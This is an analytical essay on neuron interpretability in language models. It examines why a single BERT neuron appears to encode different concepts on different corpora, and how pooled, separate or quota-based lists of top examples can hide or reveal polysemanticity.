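Small samples also limit the random-direction control. Random directions did two percentage points better than neurons, but given the sampling error, neurons could really be anywhere from about 19 points better to about 22 points worse. The result rules out a large advantage for neurons but not a moderate one. Even this range is somewhat too narrow, because it treats the sets as independent. In the Quora corpus, the most distant 1% of sentences in the embedding space account for 48% of top activations, so many of the sets probably drew on the same few sentences.

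The annotators seem to have been the researchers themselves, since the paper says "we annotated". Because they didn't know which sets were random, their expectations are unlikely to explain the gap between 80% and 14%. Their expectations could more easily have affected the count of distinct patterns. A reader can usually tell a Quora question from a line in a novel, so the annotators would often have known which corpus a set came from. They also had to decide when two patterns were different. If a neuron's top sentences are about songs on one corpus and films on another, a strict reader might count two patterns, and a more generous one might count a single pattern about popular entertainment.

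It is harder to find a single description for neuron 221. Song titles, dated events and characters taking out objects have nothing obvious in common, and any phrase broad enough to cover all three would cover a great deal else. The neuron may still be a detector of songs, and the top sentences from novels may activate it only weakly, even though they rank highest in that corpus. But in the study, the ranges of activation on different corpora overlap, which is some evidence against this as a general explanation. One clear case is enough to prove that the illusion can occur, but the study's figures are much less reliable for estimating how often it does.

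### Testing on several corpora

Bolukbasi and colleagues advise researchers to test their hypotheses on more than one corpus. For neuron 221, a researcher would write "song titles" after reading the Quora list, repeat the search on novels, and check whether the description still fits. This requires only one more run of the model.

A description that fails when tested on other corpora was at least too narrow. Passing the test makes a description safer, but it may still describe an arbitrary direction, for which the BERT study reports the same illusion. Shi and colleagues add that testing on other corpora does not show whether the model uses the direction at all. To find out, a researcher has to change the activation and see what happens to the output, as Arora and colleagues did with their "Texas" neurons.

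The random-direction control also takes little work. Anyone who reports that, say, 60% of a model's neurons have a clear pattern could also have annotators judge random directions from the same layer and report the percentage with a clear pattern. If that were also 60%, the neurons' percentage would be no reason to study them individually.

Some recent methods use more than one corpus without testing descriptions across them. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system for describing polysemantic neurons, collects strongly activating text from a large set of chatbot conversations and from FineWeb, a corpus of web pages. It combines the two, as Choi and colleagues did for Llama, and writes its explanations from the result. Patterns from both sources can therefore appear, but the system doesn't run the cross-corpus test that Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend.

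## Why one neuron shows different patterns on different corpora

Neuron 221's activation on a sentence depends only on the sentence and the model. So when a change of corpus turns the top ten examples from song titles into dated events, the neuron is the same and only the sentences being ranked are different. This doesn't explain why the top sentences from one corpus have so much in common with each other and so little with the top sentences from the next.

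Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect to the geometry of BERT's sentence vectors and to annotators' tendency to read too much into the examples. Nanda thinks instead that several features raise the same neuron's activation by different amounts, so the top examples from each corpus reflect the strongest feature it contains. Neuron 221 may have nothing in particular to do with songs if the geometric explanation is right, whereas under Nanda's explanation it responds to songs as well as to dates and objects.

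### Corpora in separate regions

A sentence's 768 numbers are its coordinates in a 768-dimensional space. Bolukbasi and colleagues suspected that their four corpora lie in different regions of this space, so the sentences farthest in the direction of neuron 221 would be in a different place for each corpus. Similarly, the northernmost villages of Italy are Alpine and those of Australia are tropical, but neither fact shows what "north" means.

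The corpora formed distinct clusters when their sentences were drawn on a flat map using UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. A linear classifier also told the corpora apart with high accuracy. It computes a weighted sum of a sentence's 768 numbers for each corpus and picks the corpus with the highest total.

This isn't very surprising, since one corpus consists of questions and another of lines from novels. The classifier can also use whichever directions separate the corpora best, so it could succeed even if the corpora overlap a lot along neuron 221. To measure the overlap, the team compared the ranges of a neuron's top ten activations for each pair of corpora. The ranges overlapped in 38% of cases, which the team takes as a sign that unrelated sentences can have similar activations. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one corpus had higher activations than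 any of the ten from the other. One would expect such gaps if the corpora contained features of different strengths, but the team doesn't report how large the gaps were.

Separate regions can explain why the top sentences differ between corpora, but not why the ten from a single corpus should resemble each other.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

To explain the resemblance, Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept.

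- A global concept has a direction along which it becomes more and more common, wherever in the space one starts. Going north, June days get longer in Italy and in Australia alike.
- A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but the direction works only in the region where one corpus lies. Going north makes the weather colder in Italy and warmer in Australia.
- A local concept is a cluster with no direction. Sentences about mathematics might lie close to "e = mc²" without there being any direction in which mathematics becomes steadily more common. German is a local concept in Italy, because most of its speakers live near the Austrian border.

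The team hypothesizes that annotators mostly pick up local concepts. The sentences furthest along a direction often lie close together in BERT's space, where neighbours tend to have similar content. A reader then attributes their common topic to the direction itself, like a traveller who visits Italy's northernmost villages and concludes that "north" means "German-speaking".

### Token frequencies along a neuron

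Global and dataset-level concepts should be detectable across a neuron's whole range of activation. The team tested for this using individual tokens as stand-ins for concepts. They sorted the sentences in a corpus by the neuron's activation, divided them into five equal groups, and counted how often a token appeared in each. They would call a neuron and token pair monotonic if the counts were, for example, 50, 41, 33, 20 and 12, because the counts fall at every step. In the Quora corpus, "quick" becomes steadily rarer as the activation of neuron 275 rises.

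Five different counts can come in 5! = 120 orders, and only two of these rise or fall all the way. In any one corpus, a token unrelated to the neuron would be monotonic 2/120 of the time, or 1.7%. Among the 915 tokens that occur at least 100 times in every corpus, the actual figure was between 23% and 30%, depending on the corpus. Only 1.9% of token-neuron pairs were monotonic in all four corpora, but the probability that an unrelated pair would be is (1/60)⁴, or about one in 13 million.

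BERT therefore seems to have some global concepts, while many trends show up in only one or two corpora. But the drop to 1.9% probably exaggerates how many trends are specific to a corpus. A token that occurs 100 times appears only about 20 times in each group, and random variation alone would typically shift that count by four or five, which is enough to hide a mild trend.

The direction of the trends is less sensitive to this problem. In the novels and the Wikipedia question-answering passages, 7.4% of pairs were monotonic in both corpora, and 5.9% moved the same way in both. The two corpora therefore agreed on direction for 80% of the pairs that were monotonic in both, whereas unrelated trends would agree half the time. For the other pairings of corpora, agreement ranged from 83% to 98% and was highest between the two corpora that come from Wikipedia. This counts against the idea that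 each corpus has its own unrelated set of directions.

The tokens with the most trends are mainly common words. "Can" shows a trend along 120 of the 768 neurons, "is" along 99 and "she" along 70. Such words indicate a sentence's type more than its topic, so these results are weak evidence about whether songs or dates are global concepts. They also don't show that neurons are special, because the team didn't repeat the test with random directions. If the average position of sentences containing "can" differs slightly from that of other sentences, many arbitrary directions would show a trend too.

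### Are the top sentences neighbours?

Bolukbasi and colleagues devised a separate measure for the claim about local concepts. For each of a direction's top ten sentences, they found the ten closest sentences in the full space and used the dot product to record how similar these were to the top sentence. They also recorded how similar the top sentences were to each other. If the top sentences are neighbours, the two sets of similarities should be about the same.

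To compare the sets, they sorted each into bins and calculated a locality score,

L = Σ min(h₁(i), h₂(i)) / Σ max(h₁(i), h₂(i)),

where h₁(i) and h₂(i) are the numbers of similarities from each set that fall in bin i. Identical histograms score 1, and histograms with no overlap score 0. If the counts were (0, 2, 6, 2) and (4, 4, 2, 0), the score would be 4/16, or 0.25.

The annotators tended to find patterns in directions whose top sentences were closer together. Directions in which they saw a pattern had an average score of 0.026, against 0.010 for the rest. A difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0004), although the evidence is weaker within each of the two Wikipedia corpora (p = 0.09 and 0.064).

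The team goes further and concludes that the patterns arise primarily from local geometry. This is hard to reconcile with a score of 0.026 on a scale that runs to 1. Taken at face value, the score means the top sentences were usually much less alike than real neighbours are, even when they shared a pattern. But the score also depends on the width of the bins, so the absolute numbers are weak evidence for or against the team's conclusion.

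Sentences that share a feature tend to be neighbours because they share it. If a song feature put ten questions at the top of neuron 221, it would also make their vectors similar. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge that a high score can't distinguish a local concept from a global one. They add that a global concept cannot explain a direction whose meaning changes between corpora. But this follows only if each direction contains a single global concept. If songs and dates each have a global direction, and neuron 221 overlaps with both, its pattern can change without any local concept.

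### Outliers and over-reading

A neuron's top examples come from the edge of the space, where sentences may be unusual. In the Quora corpus, the top-ten lists of 768 neurons have 7,680 places, but only 4,551 different sentences fill them. A question about a word in a Snoop Dogg lyric is in the top ten of 56 neurons, and a request for songs like one by Noel Gallagher is in the top ten of 40. Both are among the sentences farthest, on average, from the rest of the corpus. The most distant 1% of sentences, about 1,600 of them, fill 48% of the places.

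If questions about songs, full of nested quotation marks, reach the top ten of dozens of neurons, then finding song titles among neuron 221's top sentences is weaker evidence that it has a special connection with songs. Still, outliers can't be the whole explanation. The team reports that the illusion persisted after they removed the most distant 1% of sentences, and also after they removed the most distant 10%.

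Bolukbasi and colleagues also attribute part of the illusion to the annotators. Both annotators saw a pattern in only 14% of the random sets, but one of the two saw a pattern in another 38%. On average, a single annotator found a pattern in about a third of these sets of unrelated sentences. Patterns were easier to find because they had to cover only three of the ten sentences in a set. Some annotators also reported patterns far more often than others, with rates ranging from 0.56 to 1.6 per set.

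Readers who imagine a pattern in one corpus will seldom imagine the same one in another, so over-reading probably inflates the average of 2.5 patterns per neuron. But it does not explain neuron 221 well, because that neuron's examples are plain enough that most readers would agree on what they show.

### Several features with different weights

Bolukbasi and colleagues come close to Nanda's explanation in a thought experiment. They imagine a corpus in which every sentence expresses exactly one concept, and a direction that mixes ten global concepts. The top ten sentences might then express ten different concepts, and a reader would see no pattern. Nanda's idea is, in effect, that the mixture is uneven, so one concept usually dominates the top sentences.

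Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, give a formula that makes this precise. They write the activations of a whole layer as a sum of features. For a single neuron, the formula becomes

activation ≈ b + f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here f₁ is how strongly the first feature is present in the text, w₁ is how much that feature raises this neuron, and b is a constant. The weights don't change after training, so only the f's can differ between corpora.

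Suppose a neuron has a weight of 5 for songs, 4 for dates and 3 for characters taking out objects. These numbers and the three corpora in the table are invented. For simplicity, b is 0 and each sentence contains one feature, with a strength of 1.

| Corpus | Features present | Highest activation | What a reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Songs, objects | 5 | Songs |
| Encyclopedia | Dates, objects | 4 | Dates |
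| Novels | Objects | 3 | Objects |

The neuron responds to objects in all three corpora, but only someone reading the novels would see this, because in the other two the texts that activate it most all contain a feature with a larger weight. The reader of each corpus correctly identifies something the neuron responds to but mistakenly concludes that it responds to nothing else.

Real text would be messier. If an encyclopedia sentence gave a date and described somebody taking out an object, its activation would be 4 + 3 = 7, higher than any song question's. The frequency of each pattern also matters. If the questions corpus had only three sentences about songs, they would take the first three places, and sentences about something else would fill the remaining seven. The list would look mixed, and a reader might dismiss the three song sentences as noise.

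Several studies have found neurons that respond to more than one kind of text. In the small one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues examined, a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Another, neuron 489, responds to a range of languages other than English, and Arabic makes up only a small fraction of the text that activates it. Arabic script accounts for just 0.13% of tokens in the training data. The team found only one neuron with any Arabic among its top 20 examples, and only one of those examples was Arabic. Yet the model's main feature for Arabic script has a weight of at least 0.1, positive or negative, on 27 neurons. In a corpus where Arabic was the only language other than English, neuron 489 should look like an Arabic neuron.

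The most literal test of the weighted sum comes from image networks. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes each neuron by a short list of weighted concepts, fitted to its activations on all the images and not just the strongest. One neuron in ResNet-50, an image classifier, has weights of 2.78 for snowmobiles, 2.60 for skis and 1.97 for sleds. It also responds more weakly to dogs, which methods based on top examples missed. On a collection of dog photographs, it would presumably look like a dog neuron.

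Oikarinen and Weng tested these descriptions by using them to predict activations on new images. For ResNet-50, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.38, twice that of the best method that gives each neuron a single description. A correlation of 0.38 still accounts for only about 14% of the variation, so a few named concepts and their weights capture only part of what these neurons do. The neurons may respond to things missing from the list of concepts, or the model that identified the concepts in each image may have made too many mistakes.

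In *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, Foote (2024) separated the examples that activate a GPT-2 Small neuron by how they activate it. Foote looked at the product of each input value and its weight, before the neuron adds these products up. For example, if a neuron has weights (3, 1, 1), the inputs (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 6) both give a total of 7, but the products are (6, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 6), so the neuron is equally active for quite different reasons.

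Foote took texts that reached at least 75% of a neuron's maximum activation and grouped those with similar products. One neuron in layer 7 had six groups. Another had a main group almost 50 times as large as a second one, so a list of twenty examples could easily contain none of the rarer kind. On a corpus without the common kind, the rarer one would probably make up most of the list, though Foote searched only one corpus.

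This study also gives some support to the geometric explanation. When Foote grouped the texts by the neuron's raw input, without the weights, the groups were already fairly distinct. The typical distance was 0.31 within a group and 0.63 between groups, and multiplying by the weights changed these to 0.21 and 0.73. Much of the grouping therefore comes from the layout of the space, and the neuron's weights sharpen it.

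### What random directions can settle

Nanda's explanation applies to any direction, because every feature has some weight, however small, along every direction. It therefore predicts that a random direction will show different patterns on different corpora, as a neuron does. It explains less well why the patterns for random directions were so clear in BERT. Annotators found patterns about as often for random directions as for neurons, and the patterns covered about as many sentences, an average of 6.9 out of ten for random directions and 6.8 for neurons.

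Suppose BERT's space held 10,000 features pointing in unrelated directions. By a rough calculation, the heaviest feature along a random direction of length 1 would typically have a weight of about 0.14, and the tenth heaviest about 0.11. Because these weights are so close, small differences in how strongly each feature was present would determine which sentences ranked highest, and the top ten would often have little in common, as in the thought experiment with ten concepts. A geometric explanation avoids this problem because it requires only a group of similar sentences at the far end of the direction.

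Nanda's explanation can still work if certain features tend to occur together. A question about a song lyric is likely to contain features for questions, quotation marks, music and requests for a meaning, and their weights add together. A corpus with many such questions would have many sentences with nearly the same total. But describing a group of features that usually occur together amounts to describing a cluster of similar sentences, so the two explanations no longer conflict.

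They would still differ over whether a model's own axes are special. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested this in twelve language models, using coordinates of the residual stream, the same kind of unit as neuron 221. For a property such as how pleasant a word's meaning is, they used some of the words to find the coordinate that correlated best with it, then measured the correlation on the others. They repeated the procedure after rotating the space at random. A rotation leaves every distance between points unchanged, so the clusters stay the same and only the axes move.

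The original axes did better than the rotated ones on all five kinds of property, by an average of 0.018 for grammatical correctness and up to 0.054 for ratings of how people perceive things through the senses. The rotation should have made no difference if only the clusters mattered. The advantage is small, and an optimised rotation did far better than the original axes in every model. De Varda and colleagues found that the advantage was close to zero before training and grew during training, so the models mostly learned it.

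These coordinates thus carry slightly heavier weights on some features than random directions do, but the difference is much too small for the BERT experiment to detect. Such a small difference also fits with *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which describes the residual stream as having no privileged basis to a first approximation and reports that the extracted features did not correlate strongly with any single coordinate. The BERT result on random directions is therefore about what we would expect under either explanation.

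Feed-forward neurons would make a better test because, as *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains, their activation function can encourage features to line up with neurons. If features do line up this way, a neuron should have fewer features with larger weights than a random direction in the same layer, and should keep its pattern more often when the corpus changes. If patterns depend only on clusters, they should change equally often for neurons and random directions.

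Some feed-forward neurons may be consistent across corpora. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that raise the probability of one particular next token are less prone to the illusion, because they should behave in much the same way wherever that token is likely to come next. These neurons' top examples came from at least two of the smaller datasets that make up the Pile, a large training corpus. Two datasets is a weak test of consistency, however, and the argument doesn't include a comparison with random directions.

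### Behaviour along the whole axis

If neuron 221's activation is a weighted sum that includes a weight for songs, questions about songs should activate it more than otherwise similar questions, even when neither comes near the top ten. If the neuron instead responds to a local concept, there is no reason to expect this difference outside the cluster.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, looked at entire distributions of activations in BERT, GPT-2 and Llama, again for coordinates of the models' hidden states. They took labelled text, such as news articles sorted into world, sports, business and technology, and plotted a coordinate's activations separately for each label. Each label gave a roughly bell-shaped curve. For the coordinates with the strongest activations, the curves had different centres and overlapped only a little. The curves overlapped much more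 for coordinates with weaker activations and in early layers.

Haider and colleagues then used the curves to remove one topic at a time from a model. In GPT-2, on text sorted into 14 categories, setting the chosen coordinates to zero reduced accuracy on the target category by 81 percentage points and on the other categories by 15. When they zeroed only activations within the target category's usual range, accuracy fell by 78 points on the target category and 1.5 on the others. Activations for different categories must therefore fall in somewhat different parts of a coordinate's range.

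This fits Nanda's explanation, since removing the articles on one topic would leave the next-highest curve at the top. But a cluster would also produce a bell-shaped curve when projected onto almost any axis, and the study includes no random directions for comparison. It also measured the ranges separately within each collection. The evidence would be stronger if sports articles from a newspaper and from an encyclopedia occupied the same range on the same coordinate.

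The trends in token frequency come closest to such a comparison. They usually run in the same direction on different corpora, which suggests that they come from fixed weights rather than from patterns that exist only within one corpus. These trends, together with the neurons that have several distinct groups of examples, make Nanda's explanation of why a neuron's pattern changes the more plausible one. The geometry of the space is still needed to explain why arbitrary directions have such clear patterns.

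Editing individual sentences would be a more direct test for neuron 221. A researcher could take a question about a song, which already has a high activation, and add a date. If the neuron has separate positive weights for songs and dates, the activation should usually rise further, just as the invented encyclopedia sentence reached 7. If songs and dates are instead two clusters that happen to lie at the far end of the axis in their own corpora, the date would move the question away from the song cluster, and there would be no reason to expect a higher activation.

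## Whether combining corpora exposes or hides the other patterns

Nanda suggests looking for a neuron's top examples in the text the model was trained on, since those examples can depend on the corpus. He considers this only a partial remedy, because he thinks the BERT result points to a real problem that the choice of corpus doesn't remove.

A neuron gets its weights from training, so it probably responds to things that occur in the training text, and searching that text should turn up examples of them. Searching the training text also stops a researcher from settling, even by accident, on whichever corpus gives the neatest pattern.

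Few researchers can do this properly, because most developers don't publish their training data. Gerstner and Schütze chose OLMo-7B largely because its training data is public. Even so, a pattern that occurs once in ten million tokens would appear only about twice in their 20-million-token sample. They also cut long documents short, so text that tends to come late, such as a bibliography, is probably rarer in the sample than in the training data.

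A description based on training text may also be a poor guide to other text. For example, a search of BERT's training data would leave out the Quora questions, so it would miss neuron 221's song-title pattern. Someone who wanted to use BERT on Quora questions might never find the pattern that mattered most to them.

### One ranking for several corpora

The larger difficulty is that a search of the whole training distribution ranks very different kinds of text together. Suppose a neuron responds with different strengths to songs, dates and characters taking out objects. The activations in this table are invented.

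| Corpus | Pattern | Six highest activations |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Songs | 5.3, 5.1, 5.0, 4.8, 4.7, 4.5 |
| Encyclopedia | Dates | 4.9, 4.6, 4.2, 4.1, 4.0, 3.9 |
| Novels | Objects | 3.4, 3.2, 3.1, 3.0, 2.9, 2.8 |

Someone who reads the three lists separately will find three patterns. If they pool the corpora and keep the six sentences with the highest activations (5.3, 5.1, 5.0, 4.9, 4.8 and 4.7), they get five about songs and one with a date. They would probably write down "songs" and dismiss the date as noise. No sentence from the novels appears, although the neuron responds to objects exactly as before.

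Pooling corpora can make a neuron look more monosemantic than a separate list for each corpus would. Differences between the separate lists are evidence that the neuron responds to several things, and the pooled list hides most of those differences.

The sentence with the highest activation in a corpus reaches the pooled top k only if fewer than k sentences from the other corpora have higher activations. A longer list may not help much, because the first sentence from the novels comes after every question and encyclopedia sentence with an activation above 3.4, and in a large corpus there could be thousands.

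Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the top-ten activation ranges of two corpora overlapped in 38% of cases, which suggests that pooling two corpora would hide one of them completely in the other 62%. If the ranges don't overlap, the pooled top ten all come from one corpus. If they do overlap, each corpus supplies at least one sentence, because its top sentence has a higher activation than the other corpus's tenth.

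The remaining 38% is an upper limit on how often a pooled top ten could show both patterns. The real figure must be lower, because the team required at least three sentences to identify a pattern, so a corpus that supplies only one can't show it.

Pooling all four corpora would make the other patterns harder to see, especially those in the smallest corpus, the Wikipedia question-answering passages. These passages make up 58,645 of the 624,712 sentences, or 9.4%. Even if a neuron's activations had the same distribution in every corpus, there would be a 37% chance that the pooled top ten included no sentences from these passages, and only a 6% chance that it included at least three.

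A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the activations are. Activations in this layer of BERT typically fall between −1 and 1. If ten questions had activations between 0.92 and 0.95 and ten encyclopedia sentences had activations between 0.88 and 0.91, the top ten of the pooled list would all be questions, even though the neuron responds almost equally to both.

A pooled list still shows which texts in the mixture activate the neuron most strongly, which is enough for the modest claim that Nanda defends. But it is poor evidence that the neuron responds to nothing else.

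### Separate lists and quotas

A quota is a compromise between separate lists and a pooled one. The researcher reserves a fixed number of places for each corpus and fills them with the texts from that corpus that activate the neuron most. The three methods give these results for the invented neuron.

| Method | Sentences to read | Songs | Dates | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lists of six | 18 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
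| Pooled list of six | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Quota of two per corpus | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All three methods use the same activations, so they need practically the same amount of compute. They differ mainly in how much someone has to read, which matters when a model has hundreds of thousands of neurons.

Two sentences are too few to establish a pattern, so a real quota would have to be larger. A quota can also lead readers to read too much into corpora where the neuron barely responds. If its highest activation in the novels had been 0.2, the top two sentences would still have been listed, and a reader might well have found something they had in common. Printing the activation beside each sentence largely solves this.

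Deciding what counts as a separate corpus is harder. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responds to many languages, including a little Arabic. If the researcher treats all web text as one corpus, a quota for each corpus won't reveal the Arabic. A quota for each language would, but it might still hide a pattern that occurs only in recipes or legal contracts. The more the method depends on categories chosen in advance, the less likely it is to reveal features nobody thought to list.

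One way around this is to divide the examples by how the neuron activates rather than by corpus. Gerstner and Schütze do this for gated neurons, making a separate list for each combination of signs of the neuron's two terms. Their "again" neuron has a positive gate term and a negative input term in 67.7% of cases, and its strongest activations with these signs usually come just before an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". All these examples come from a sample of the model's own training data, so the right corpus would not have been enough to find the "again" pattern without the separate lists.

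Another way is to pool the examples first and divide them afterwards. In *NeuronScope*, a language model writes a deliberately broad description of the examples, a second step splits it into separate conditions, and a clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar meanings. In the layers tested, the system found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 groups per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.2 to 2.5 in two smaller models. Splitting and grouping should help with a mixed list that a reader would otherwise describe too vaguely. But clustering can't recover a pattern if no examples of it were in the pool, and the system's developers acknowledge that the results may depend on how diverse the examples are.

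### Web text and Python code

The 38% figure comes from coordinates of BERT's sentence vectors, so it may not apply to feed-forward neurons. Nanda has proposed a replication that would help to settle this, using small models he trained on a mixture of Python code and web text from the C4 corpus. The open problem is to find neurons that look monosemantic on web text and on Python separately, but respond to importantly different patterns in each, making them polysemantic on the two combined. He offered to supply the top examples for each corpus, but nobody seems to have published a solution.

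The models learned from both kinds of text, so a difference between the lists could not be due to unfamiliar text. Some have only one layer, which makes a neuron's effect on the output easy to read. Nanda also trained matching GELU and SoLU versions from the same starting weights, using the same data in the same order, so a researcher could compare them to check whether SoLU makes the illusion less common.

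Looking only for neurons whose combined list is mixed can miss neurons that respond to different patterns in different corpora. Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 8 on import statements in Python and 5 on recipes in web text. If there are enough import statements, they will fill the combined list too. The neuron will then look monosemantic on web text, on Python and on the mixture, even though it responds to both patterns. Comparing the separate lists for Python and web text would show both.

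But two patterns that look different may come from a single feature. A neuron that detects the beginning of a list could activate most strongly on an opening square bracket in Python and on the colon before a recipe's ingredients. The researcher would have to try new text, such as a shopping list inside a Python comment, before calling the neuron polysemantic.

### Neurons that predict one token

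Neo, Cohen and Barez argue in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* that neurons promoting one particular next token may be less affected by the choice of corpus. They also point to the variety of the Pile, which combines code, books, academic writing and other text.

To find such neurons, they gave each neuron the score

s = max over tokens t of (w_out · e_t),

where e_t is the vector that represents token t in the model's vocabulary. A high score means that the neuron's output points strongly towards some token, such as "go". They took the highest-scoring neurons in the last few layers of GPT-2 and Pythia models, ran 10,000 prompts from the Pile, and kept the top 20 for each neuron. They then paired each neuron with attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer, if those heads helped to activate it on some of the prompts but not on others.

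For 50 of these pairs, they counted how many of the Pile's component datasets the top prompts came from. Four sets of top prompts came from two datasets, ten from three, fifteen from four, twelve from five, and nine from six or more, for an average of 4.3 datasets per set.

This is reasonable evidence that the top examples were not all of one kind, but the count shows little about how evenly the datasets were represented. Nineteen prompts from one dataset and one from another would count as two datasets. Some neurons also appear in more than one pair, so the 50 pairs may cover considerably fewer than 50 neurons. Neo and colleagues warn that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in a specific context, such as natural-language text, because the top prompts might then come from one dataset.

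Their examples suggest that these neurons may be more consistent in what they predict than in what activates them. One head helps activate the "number" neuron in phrases about rankings, such as "peaked at number one", and another in phrases like "passport number". In GPT-2 Small, a head paired with the "then" neuron is active in shell scripts, where "then" follows an "if" condition.

On a corpus of code, the top examples for this neuron might all be shell scripts, while on novels they would presumably be ordinary narrative. A reader describing the text before the peak would give two unrelated descriptions, but one looking at what came next would write "the next word is 'then'" both times. The argument is therefore more convincing for descriptions of a neuron's output than for descriptions of its input. One could test this directly by making a separate list of top examples for each component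 of the Pile and counting how often the expected token comes next.

### Descriptions tested in other languages

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tests whether descriptions of units hold across languages. It used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian to test sparse autoencoder units from Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The descriptions of these units come from top examples, much as those of neurons do. Serbian is useful for this test because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert one into the other without changing the words.

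Karne selected units that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose Neuronpedia descriptions were about content, such as "Olympic athletes". If a unit's description is right, the unit should also be active on other versions of the sentence. The table gives the percentage of cases in which it wasn't, for the earliest and latest of the four layers tested.

| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
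|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian translation | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

In layer 53, the average for Serbian is about four times the average for English. The layer 40 "Olympic athletes" unit was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier when it was written in English, Russian or Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. In a manual check of some of the units that failed, the descriptions were largely accurate for the units' own top examples, so a reader could not have spotted the problem from those examples.

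The measured gap between English and Serbian is probably too large, because only units active in English and Russian were selected. Karne accepts this and treats the figures as upper bounds. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets doesn't have this problem, and the failure rate in layer 53 was still 1.35 times as high for Cyrillic as for Latin, with a 95% interval of 1.23 to 1.48. The test also looked only at the last token of each sentence, so a unit that counted as inactive may have been active on an earlier word.

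These failures differ from the one in BERT, where the description "song titles" left out other things that neuron 221 responded to. The description "Olympic athletes" was too broad because it covered sentences on which the unit was inactive.

Searching the training distribution would do little to expose such a failure. Karne cites figures that put English at 40–45% of pages in recent snapshots of Common Crawl, an archive of the web, and Serbian at 0.2–0.27%. If a unit responded equally well to both languages and the training text had these proportions, a list of twenty examples would include any Serbian only about one time in twenty. A list with no Serbian is therefore likely whether or not the unit works in Serbian. Karne suggests drawing top examples from several languages, in effect a quota, but leaves this for others to test.

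Some evidence also suggests that a few languages can dominate a pooled list. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) tested whether explanations could predict which sentences and tokens activated a unit. Predictions of activity were right 85% of the time on average, but they identified only 64% of the cases in which the unit was active. The study attributes the misses to explanations that mainly reflect top examples from one or a few languages and neglect weaker ones. However, weak activations may be hard to predict even within one language, so pooling may not account for all of the difference.

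No comparable test seems to have been published for feed-forward neurons, nor any test of whether neuron descriptions written from web text hold on chat conversations. *NeuronScope* and the work of Choi and colleagues pool chat and web text, so chat examples appear only if their activations rank among the highest across both. Keeping separate lists for chat and web text would be a small change, and worth making for any model that people mainly use for chat.

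### A test to run

Checking all this on the feed-forward neurons in Nanda's small models takes little computing power.

1. Take the same number of tokens from C4 and from Python code, so that neither dominates because of its size. Set half of each sample aside for testing.
2. Choose 50 neurons at random from one feed-forward layer, and 50 random directions in the same layer's activation space. Run the model on the other half of each sample and save every passage's highest activation, its peak token and its source.
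3. Make a separate top-20 list for each corpus. Shuffle the lists for neurons and random directions together, and add some lists of random passages. Ask two people to write down the pattern in each list, or "none", without telling them which kind of list it is.
4. Compare the two patterns for each neuron. If they differ, look for a simple description that covers both, and check that the neuron is clearly active in both corpora. One could require the lower of the two maximum activations to be at least a quarter of the higher one. Any such threshold is arbitrary, so choose it before looking at the results.
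5. Test each description on the half of the other corpus that was set aside. Use keywords or a language model to find passages that fit the description, match them with passages of similar length that don't, and compare the activations. If the fitting passages have higher activations, the neuron still responds to the pattern and other text merely outranked it. If there is no difference, the description doesn't carry over to that corpus. Where too few passages fit, write some.
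6. Merge the two lists for each neuron, keep the top 20 passages, and count how often a pattern disappears.

Steps 4 to 6 apply to the random directions too. Excluding the lists of random passages, each person would have 200 lists to read, which would take about five hours at a minute and a half per list. If about half of the neurons changed their pattern, the margin of error would be roughly 14 percentage points for that share and about 20 points for the difference between neurons and random directions. That is too imprecise to detect a slight advantage for neurons. But if random directions changed their pattern 80% of the time and neurons only 40%, that would be good evidence that training had lined features up with individual neurons.

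## Whether a shortened example still triggers the neuron

Researchers often cut a top example down until little more than the triggering text remains. In *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda asks how often this works and rates the question suitable for beginners. Nobody seems to have published a direct answer for feed-forward neurons.

A shortened example needs to do more than activate the neuron. A search that keeps adding text will eventually find text that activates the neuron strongly enough, because the whole passage always gives full activation. But if that text is 600 tokens long, the reader has gained very little. The search also fails if it finds four tokens that activate the neuron for a different reason from the original passage, and this failure is harder to notice.

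### Cropped displays and cropped inputs

Many tools shorten examples without running the model again. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act* prompt shows the explaining model 24 tokens around the peak. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method for explaining sparse autoencoder units, displays up to 18 tokens on either side of the peak and marks every stretch where the activation is at least 60% of the maximum. Both use activations from the original passage, so the visible words alone may not be enough to activate the unit.

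Recent explanations on Neuronpedia include "office", "many" and "cute", each of which appears in the text displayed for its unit. The explaining model is instructed to answer concisely, and these explanations may be right. But if one of the units activated on its word only in rental contracts, and the only sign that the passage was a rental contract came 200 tokens earlier, outside the displayed text, the model could not have detected that condition.

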